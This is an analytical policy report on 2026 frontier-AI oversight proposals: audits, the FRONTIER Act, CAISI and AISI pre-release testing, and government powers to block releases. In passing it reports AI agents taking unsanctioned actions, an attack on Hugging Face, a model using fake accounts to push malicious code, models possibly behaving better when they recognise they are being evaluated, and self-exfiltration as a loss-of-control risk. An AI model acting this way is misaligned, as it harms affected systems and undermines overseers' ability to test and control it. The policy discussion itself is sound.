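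Miranda Bogen of CDT, who formerly led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, similarly criticizes outside testing in general. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her saying that testers can't change what companies do without other tools to support them. She cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. If checks have fallen short in industries with much longer experience of inspection, AI audits that rely only on publicity probably won't do better.

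### What changed from the June draft

The Great American AI Act draft would have required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to undergo the full process twice a year. The FRONTIER Act reserves adequacy assessments for a smaller group and gives the rest a lighter audit. This seems a sensible use of scarce expertise, but a developer with a dangerous model and $4 billion in revenue over three years would not have to show an outsider that its precautions were good enough.

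The June draft also assigned licensing to CAISI and gave it $100 million a year. King thinks Congress should still fund CAISI well so it can develop tests for other bodies to use, but he wants other officials to handle licensing and enforcement. Both versions allow fines to accumulate daily. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, observed that the June draft relied entirely on private audits and gave no agency a veto over a release. The FRONTIER Act goes further than that draft by providing for emergency orders.

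The bill may change again. Obernolte told Saxena in September that he hoped for a hearing in November. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan's new version would also require audits to cover recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people.

### Who supports which kind of audit

OpenAI asked for yearly compliance audits in its June 2026 policy blueprint, according to a post on longform.social. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules that included independent assessment. He preferred federal requirements because Congress could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications and access to sensitive information. He also supported audits in a Massachusetts bill and acknowledged that OpenAI had declined to endorse some California bills it now backed.

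OpenAI wants compulsory federal audits, but sources differ on how far it supports the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI backs the bill, while amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists support provisions of it. The narrower claim is better supported, because Lehane didn't name a federal bill, so his statement doesn't commit OpenAI to the whole text. Anthropic endorsed the Illinois audits and, according to Broadband Breakfast, has suggested something similar to the FRONTIER Act's outside evaluators.

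Most of the praise for the FRONTIER Act among advocates comes from *What They're Saying*, a collection from the office of Rep. Trahan, a sponsor with an obvious reason to make it flattering. Several contributors still included criticisms. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted clearer auditing provisions. Nathan Calvin of Encode considered it "meaningfully better" than the June draft but said important issues remained unresolved. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation was more enthusiastic, and liked that the bill would leave most of the industry alone and let oversight methods evolve with the technology.

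Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on emerging technology, was more critical. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, warned that the market for verification would take years to set up, while the bill would override state laws immediately. He also objected that developers would still decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified its release. ARI added that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This matters for audits too, because an auditor who visits twice a year may need an employee to point out where to look.

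Some members of Congress want more than either sponsor proposed. In a September letter to OpenAI about its rogue agents, Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office (2026) argued that the company's conduct showed the need for mandatory independent auditing, which his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require.

### Whether there is a standard to audit against

TechNet's Ninia Linero told an Illinois committee in May 2026 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certification or clear guidance from regulators. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, was still making this argument in December. He said lawmakers must first define what an audit measures and against what standard, and suggested borrowing from established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption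 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

This objection is only moderately strong against the Illinois law. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether the right executive approved a release, without a national theory of AI safety. NYU Stern makes the same reply, calling the Illinois audit "relatively modest". But the act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and none exist for frontier safety. Auditors could borrow general practices for gathering evidence and documenting conclusions, but they would still have to decide for themselves what "substantially complied" means, and two honest auditors could reach different answers. NYU Stern suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance, which would be cheap and could be ready before 2028.

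The frameworks themselves are a bigger problem. SaferAI found vague wording in many of them, and even an auditor with full access would have to work with that wording. NYU Stern therefore wants developers to write concrete frameworks and other states to set substantive standards for those frameworks. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, which neither California nor Illinois has done.

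TechNet's complaint is much stronger against the adequacy assessments in the FRONTIER Act. A verification organization would have to weigh a model's benefits against the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose one assessor estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model contributes to a $1 trillion disaster, and another estimates 1 in 10,000. The expected yearly loss is $1 billion under the first estimate and $100 million under the second. If the assessors simply compare expected gains and losses, a model with benefits worth $500 million a year would fail with the first and pass with the second, and no existing test could show which of them was right.

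The bill also asks people chosen for their knowledge of AI safety to estimate economic and social benefits, which requires different expertise. A narrower question would be easier to defend, such as whether the developer's precautions match the dangers its own tests have revealed.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a related problem in OpenAI's blueprint. It argued that the duties listed there would have to be introduced in sequence, because third-party audits and several other requirements depend on methods that don't exist yet. On this view, lawmakers should fund the methods first. Fathom concludes almost the opposite, that competing organizations will improve their methods only if the law creates work for them. Both could be partly right. Compliance audits can start now, and what auditors learn from them would help in designing adequacy assessments. For the first few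 years, officials should treat the conclusions of those assessments as expert opinion.

### Whether there are enough auditors

NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress called the Illinois requirement premature because no certified auditors existed. NYU Stern thought this argument was weak because companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and the law will encourage people to enter the field. NYU Stern's view is plausible for compliance audits, because only a few companies will need one and firms that already audit other businesses can hire technical specialists.

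Licensed verification is more demanding, and Carson's prediction that it will take years seems realistic. The FRONTIER Act would not require it until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organization with room for a client, so developers would not have to hire a verifier before one is available. The drawback is that very large developers would have only the lighter audit if the Under Secretary is slow to license or no organization qualifies.

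The amuse on X newsletter warns that a shortage of auditors would protect established companies. It gives the example of a bridge inspection rule under which only three firms qualify and the wait for an appointment is nine months, which would effectively ban new bridges. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require a developer to get a favourable report before releasing a model, which makes this concern less serious, and companies with little revenue or spending wouldn't need verification at all. A shortage would more likely lead to rushed assessments than delayed releases. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report yearly on the number, capacity and independence of licensed organizations.

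It is also hard to find auditors who are both competent and independent, because the people who best understand frontier models mostly work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. King expects former engineers from major AI companies to staff the new organizations. They would know what to look for, but they might also hold shares in a former employer or hope to go back. The FRONTIER Act would require the organizations to disclose their funding and review their own staff and leaders for such ties. The field is so small that SaferAI, which rates companies' frameworks, had helped one of the companies it graded write its framework.

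### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason not to upset it. At the panel that Keith reported on, state representative Doug Fiefia said Utah legislators are considering this problem as they decide whether to require audits. Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, which stops a developer from paying extra for a clean report, but an auditor could still want to please the developer to keep its business. The FRONTIER Act copies the Illinois rules for compliance audits. It leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules for verification organizations to the Under Secretary, although these organizations' judgements would matter more than compliance auditors'.

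King thinks competition among assessors will help. A developer won't want an assessor with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and an assessor that does biased or shoddy work can lose its licence. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. But developers also have a reason to prefer lenient assessors, and competition would reward leniency as readily as speed. So whether the system works depends on the threat of losing a licence.

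Under the bill, an assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had already reported the weakness and the developer had failed to act. This gives assessors a good reason to put bad news in writing. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient assessor could keep its licence for years before anything exposed the mistake. The bill would also protect licensed assessors from most lawsuits, which removes another pressure to be careful. The Under Secretary's power to have findings reproduced would be a better safeguard if the office used it routinely and chose a different assessor to do the work.

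Having few clients makes auditors more dependent on each one. If ten companies counted as very large and five auditors shared them equally, each auditor would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income from this work. Officials could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee on developers. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running its law, so part of this system is in place. Neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act provides for assigning and paying auditors this way, and adding it is probably the most useful change legislators could make to either.

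### What auditors may see

OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which shows why auditors need rights of access. An Illinois auditor would have a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The FRONTIER Act would add access to staff and systems. A verification organization would also have to describe in its report any material limit on what it could examine, so officials would know what it had been unable to check.

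Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict auditors' access, since an auditor may also work for their competitors and would be a target for spies. Illinois lets developers make auditors read documents on company premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Those precautions protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a finding that the company disputes. The FRONTIER Act allows the same restrictions in compliance audits. Its rule for verification organizations is better because it permits only reasonable measures "narrowly tailored" to protect confidential business information.

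The FRONTIER Act would also give officials more access than Illinois does. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could demand the full assessment report and its supporting material, and could challenge excessive redactions. The public would still see only the redacted copy.

Some information may be unavailable to any private firm. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His point applies mainly to tests of weapons-related abilities, where the evaluator may need classified knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. An auditor checking whether a company followed its own procedures will rarely need such knowledge.

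## Should the government test models before release?

The main argument for government testing is that private firms lack the classified knowledge that some weapons tests need. The United States and Britain test models before release, but only with the developers' consent.

### What a government test involves

Testers need both the public version of a model and a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. They need the public version to see how easily someone could get past its safeguards. But that version refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who has only that version can't easily tell whether the model lacks an ability or its safeguards are blocking it. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none.

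Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking ability partly by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. In *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10.

Other tests are more like exams. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, worked with CAISI on 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 models got roughly half of them right, and the best about two-thirds. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't memorise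 the answers.

Tests like these are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model that completes a cyber range has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with more time or better tools. AISI limited each task to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, so that it could compare models over time. Its other experiments used up to 100 million, and it expected recent models to do better with larger limits. A well-funded attacker could therefore achieve more with a model than the standard comparison would indicate.

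Results also go out of date. The version of Mythos Preview that completed both ranges appeared only a month after the first and outperformed it. Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

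The tests themselves carry some risk. In 122 test runs in late July 2026, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents using Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AISI found no real-world harm from them. But a government that asks for models without safeguards has to contain them at least as well as their developers do, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face showed that containment is hard even for a developer.

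A pre-release test would not have covered the main model in that attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

### What American developers have agreed to

CAISI's first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that allow testing before and after release. Meta is not among the five companies with agreements.

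A month later, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out a voluntary process:

1. Federal agencies create a classified test of hacking ability and choose a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides after consulting other officials.
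3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences.

The order doesn't authorise a compulsory licence or permit. It is also narrower than its title suggests. The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify. The 30 days come before release to selected partners, which may happen well before public release.

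*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation. That overlooks CAISI's agreements from the previous month, but the order did give an intelligence agency a central role. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not made it public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

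The accord that Trump and AI company leaders signed on 29 September gives government testers no role. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems. The companies also promised to make sure their models don't hack into other systems, after such incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

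Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Elon Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies grading only their own. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line that leaves open the possibility of the steps becoming law "over time".

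OpenAI's Lehane had argued three weeks earlier that AI-accelerated development required more than voluntary commitments. Signing the accord is consistent with that, since it leaves room for legislation, but it also let every signatory show the public some action without taking on legal obligations.

Self-policing has one good example in its favour. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI announced it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because internal tests had found that it did not meet safety standards. So a company's own tests can stop a release, even when stopping it is embarrassing. But the public learned about this case because OpenAI chose to announce it, and nobody outside the companies can count how often they have released a model despite a worrying result.

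### Britain and the model it didn't get to test

AISI, set up in 2023, is the best-funded government body of its kind. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI's testing had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. His answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is some of the best evidence that voluntary testing helps, although he is the minister responsible and gave no figures.

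Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September 2026, without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that comparable American organisations did get access.

Anthropic gave no public reason for skipping the UK tests, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. One possible reason, based on its launch announcement, is the model's limited release. The technology site tbreak reports that it was available only to a set of US organisations while Anthropic coordinated with the US government on wider access.

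Later that month a British official confirmed that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American authorities had reviewed them, as reported in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request may explain Anthropic's decision, but the timing is unclear. At about the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the request came later or OpenAI had already received American approval.

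The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. Asked how long this would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

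Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on AI regulation in mid-September, during the dispute. The report, summarised in an article on the legal site Mondaq, called the existing legal framework "patchy and confused". The committee wanted a new AI law, an independent oversight body and a stronger, statutory role for AISI. Narayan has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation.

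Establishing AISI in law would make it harder to abolish, but wouldn't by itself require developers to submit models. Even a compulsory test might not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. Britain can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it has little power over one that isn't sold there.

### OpenAI's plan for a compulsory test

OpenAI asked Congress to make testing compulsory in its June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The plan would work roughly like this:

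1. Congress makes CAISI permanent and gives it more money, faster hiring with competitive pay, and access to classified computers.
2. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, developers must submit the most capable models to it before public release. Later versions need another test only if they cross set thresholds.
3. CAISI examines what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how risky the resulting system is, and then recommends improvements.
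4. The developer decides whether to release the model. It publishes CAISI's findings and how it responded.
5. If CAISI misses a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer may release the model without penalty.

CAISI would have no power to approve or block a release. Developers could share a model with other testers before or during CAISI's review. For models that companies use only internally, OpenAI proposed periodic assessments by private organisations that CAISI had certified.

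OpenAI also proposed using federal procurement as an incentive. Agencies would ban from government devices any frontier system that had not undergone a "recognized safety evaluation." In sensitive settings, they would also stop buying products that rely on such systems. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology markup of the blueprint, Khan (2026) considers this one of the more enforceable parts because the government already controls what it buys. She also warns that it could limit agencies to a few established companies.

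As written, though, the ban depends on whether a model was evaluated, not on the result. A model with alarming results could still qualify for federal contracts. A harmless model might not qualify if CAISI had no time to test it, which seems to conflict with the promise that developers could release a model "without penalty" after a missed deadline. Agencies could fix the first problem by considering the findings, and the second by giving late evaluations priority.

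| Arrangement | Must developers take part? | Government access before release | What happens to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | No | As agreed with each developer | CAISI has stopped publishing its research |
| June 2026 executive order | No | Up to 30 days, before other trusted partners | Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" |
| September 2026 accord | No | None | Internal and external auditors report to a board committee |
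| AISI testing | No | As agreed with each developer | AISI publishes some results |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes, once CAISI is ready | Until a deadline set by Congress | The developer publishes the findings and its response |

Khan's main criticism is that the test would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could carry it out. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, each evaluation takes 20 days, and CAISI can do only one at a time. If three companies submit models on the same day, CAISI would finish the evaluations on days 20, 40 and 60, so the second and third models could go on sale without a completed test. The rule would be weakest when companies submitted several powerful models at once, which is when officials would most want it to work.

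She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In this example, one 30-day extension would let CAISI finish all three. That seems a better default because it still protects developers from an agency that never reaches a conclusion.

Khan accepts that keeping a single government censor out of release decisions is a legitimate aim. But she thinks the design is weakest against the worst risks, because publishing a warning doesn't prevent a release and a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe.

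### How much delay is reasonable

The time limit in the executive order was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Senate Democrats' AI Safety Board bill would give a new board access to models 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked the bill. These figures look more like bargaining positions than estimates of how long a good test takes.

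While a company waits to release a model, it loses sales, and hospitals or banks can't use the model to find flaws in their own systems. Frequent releases make this problem worse. OpenAI was ready to release Astra 6.1 within weeks of GPT-6 Astra, so if every version required a 45-day test, one test could still be under way when the next version was finished.

But giving the government 45 days of access doesn't have to delay a release by 45 days. Its testers can work while the developer finishes its own checks, as long as the developer doesn't change the model so much that the results no longer apply. OpenAI's idea of retesting only after significant changes would also help, but the threshold for "significant" would need to be set carefully, since Mythos Preview improved noticeably between two versions a month apart. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thinks a test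 with a deadline and no automatic block is hard to argue against and could even help developers. That seems right if the agency can finish in time.

### Whether CAISI could do the job

The government probably couldn't test models before release at present. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute is filling in as director.

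If five developers each submitted four models a year, $10 million would pay for all 20 evaluations at $500,000 each but leave nothing for developing new tests or standards. Khan points out that computing time is not the main expense, because running a model is much cheaper than training one. Secure facilities for classified work are harder to afford, and so are experts, because AI companies compete to hire them. The $100 million a year in the June federal draft would help, but faster hiring rules wouldn't close the pay gap between government and AI companies.

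One sensible part of OpenAI's plan is that the compulsory test would start only once CAISI was ready, but OpenAI doesn't specify who would decide that or by when. If Congress passed the requirement without the money to carry it out, testing might not start for years. A fixed start date, with funding in the same bill, would remove that reason for delay.

Khan also questions OpenAI's plan to rely on private assessors for the periodic reviews. Because there are only about five frontier developers, she thinks government staff might be able to start sooner and remain more independent than a new industry paid by the companies it assesses. She also worries that CAISI would develop its methods together with the companies it measures. CAISI needs their expertise, but it could publish the methods and keep the final say over them.

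### Secrecy and control of the tests

The executive order and OpenAI's blueprint give the leading role to different agencies. The NSA has hacking expertise and intelligence about foreign attackers that CAISI would have to borrow. But according to Mowshowitz, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks a civilian agency should do the testing mostly in the open. Ball fears that a classified process could become a licensing system in practice, because outsiders wouldn't see what officials were demanding. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises a similar concern that decisions about who may use a model are moving out of open politics.

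Putting a civilian agency in charge doesn't guarantee independence either. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that the administration plans to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and prominence. Both could happen. A larger budget would improve the tests, but the public wouldn't benefit much if the White House decided which results to release.

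Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing test questions would spoil them and a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous. Neither reason justifies hiding which models the government tested, how long it had them or whether it found serious problems. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Britain is more open, but in January Narayan declined to tell Parliament which companies had given AISI their latest models. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to its request for a meeting.

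Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer would have to publish the findings. This is a useful safeguard because the public would learn them even if the agency or the White House preferred to say nothing. A developer might still summarise them too favourably, so CAISI would need the freedom to correct the summary.

### When a company refuses

American developers have reasons to cooperate that aren't in any agreement. About ten days after the June order, the US government imposed export controls that stopped foreign users from accessing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. RUSI attributes the controls partly to a dispute over a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The controls ended on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Mowshowitz expects the security agencies to act on a sufficiently alarming test result whether or not the law requires it, and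 he expects the companies to cooperate without being explicitly told to.

Voluntary testing may therefore be fairly stable in the United States, since a company that refuses could face worse treatment later. But the pressure depends on who is in office, and companies can't predict it from published rules. A statute would give developers more certainty and the public more protection, though an administration could still run the tests badly or keep quiet about them.

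Britain has no comparable leverage over American companies, and AISI lost access to an important model without anyone having to explain why publicly. Informal pressure in the United States also has gaps. The federal government could adopt the procurement ban OpenAI proposed without waiting for Congress, and this would put pressure on companies that sell to federal agencies. But a developer that gave away its model weights and had no government customers would lose nothing by skipping the test.

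## Should the government be able to stop a release?

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would have CAISI test a model but let the developer decide whether to release it. That same month, Anthropic proposed that the government should also be able to stop a release. By December, several other plans for blocking releases were circulating. They differ mainly in how much danger officials would have to show and whether a judge would have to agree first.

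### How Anthropic moved from disclosure to blocking

A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted only a federal standard requiring developers to adopt and publish testing policies, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. In January 2026 he still called transparency legislation the right place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" because AI was progressing so quickly. It noted that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fall short of high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous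 AI*.

The detailed version is the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) wrote mainly for the US federal government. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. These developers would have to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and the automation of research that could make the other three worse. Within six months of enactment, they would also have to start using an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of their risk reports.

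Anthropic was less definite about blocking, and offered lawmakers a set of options. In the main one, a government agency could act if it found any of these violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found that a model, even with its safeguards, posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

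The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prove the first violation, officials would only need to show that a document was missing, which is much easier than forecasting a disaster and harder to do in bad faith.

The framework also lists ways to restrain the agency. Lawmakers could require it to go to court for any remedy, make it treat equally capable models alike, and forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. The last restriction is a large concession to developers. If a company and a lenient evaluator both called a dangerous model safe, officials could challenge the evaluator's qualifications or access, but they couldn't act just because they disagreed with the conclusion.

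### One model under the October draft

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly showing members of Congress a draft bill. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But the draft would give the government much narrower power to block a release than the framework's main option would.

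Suppose a developer plans to release a model in mid-March 2027, and an evaluator finds that it can guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus. The case would go roughly like this:

1. The evaluator, which has registered with the Commerce Department, completes its assessment at noon on Monday 1 March. The developer may pay for this work as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.
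2. If the evaluator considers the danger an "imminent enumerated risk", it must tell the Commerce Department by noon on Thursday 4 March.
3. The department can't stop the model itself, even if it agrees. It has to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C.
4. The judge decides whether the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.
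5. If the risk meets that test, the judge can suspend the model. If it doesn't, the developer can go ahead, and the draft bars every other federal agency from stepping in.

News reports on the draft mention no deadline for the department or the judge. The framework suggested fast-tracked lawsuits, or temporary orders that would lapse if a court didn't uphold them. The bill needs a similar provision, because a 72-hour report achieves little if the hearing takes a month and the model goes on sale in the meantime.

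In this case the size of the harm would be fairly easy to prove, since a contagious virus could hurt more than 50 people, but imminence would be much harder. The developer's lawyers could argue that nobody is known to be planning an attack and that making a virus takes months, and both might be true. Suppose the evaluator estimates a 2% chance that someone uses the model within a year for an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths, four times the threshold, but there is a 98% chance that no such attack happens. As reported, the test sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability, so judges could reasonably disagree.

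The test works better for loss of control. If a model were already copying itself off its developer's servers, few judges would doubt that the danger was imminent.

The draft leaves out many possible grounds for blocking a release. It lists biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, all of which SB 53 covers. It also omits automated AI research, one of the framework's four risks. An accident expected to cause 40 deaths and $900 million in damage would fall below both thresholds, and harm that is grave but not imminent is excluded too. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the government could block a model only for an imminent catastrophe, so the framework's procedural violations would no longer be grounds. A developer that skipped its evaluation might face a penalty, but the government couldn't block the release for that reason.

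*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that no incident disclosed by the leading labs has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The government might still have used the power to stop a release, since the draft bill requires only a risk of such harm. But it would have been difficult to persuade a judge that even the Hugging Face attack met that test.

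Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier labs had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Unlike the draft, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model without first persuading a judge, which supports his view.

### The suspension in June

The government had already shown it could stop a model without a dedicated law. Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from 12 June until 1 July 2026 because of the export controls on both models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. OraCore's *Anthropic’s suspension turns AI release into policy* cites a BBC report that officials had learned of a possible jailbreak within days of the models' release. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the problem.

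*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, Tech Policy Press, 2026) adds that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next model too, and that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule.

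The episode is the best evidence that existing powers are enough, because officials acted quickly and the company complied. It is also good evidence that those powers are poorly suited to stopping a release, because export controls govern who abroad may have a technology and wouldn't obviously stop a company from using a dangerous model in its own American offices. The public still can't judge whether the jailbreak justified 19 days without the models, or whether the government was right to restore them.

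The October draft would have required the Commerce Department to show its evidence to a judge, and a verbal account of a possible jailbreak would probably not have been enough. That would have been a useful protection if the flaw was minor, but a serious failure otherwise. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this part of the bill because it lost access to its best products for nearly three weeks.

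The draft also may not prevent a repeat of what happened in June. An order that bars foreign users from a model may not count as suspending it, although the practical effect in June was much the same. Unless Congress specifies how the new power relates to export controls, an administration that expected to lose in court could use those controls instead.

### Blocking first and arguing later

Senate negotiators have considered a blocking power that would be easier to use. In September, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill for the most advanced models. It would create a *duty of care*, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI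 bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The senators were still debating how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government must go to court before it can stop a release, and the model stays available if officials are slow or their case is weak. As described in September, the Senate version would make the company go to court instead, and its model would presumably stay off the market while it sued. The Senate approach is safer when the danger is real, but it is easier to abuse, since a developer could lose its lead over a rival even if a judge overturned the block after two months.

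The duty of care may matter more than the blocking power. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable precautions. Officials could then ask questions long before a danger became imminent. The meaning of "reasonable" would be open to dispute, as it is for auditors.

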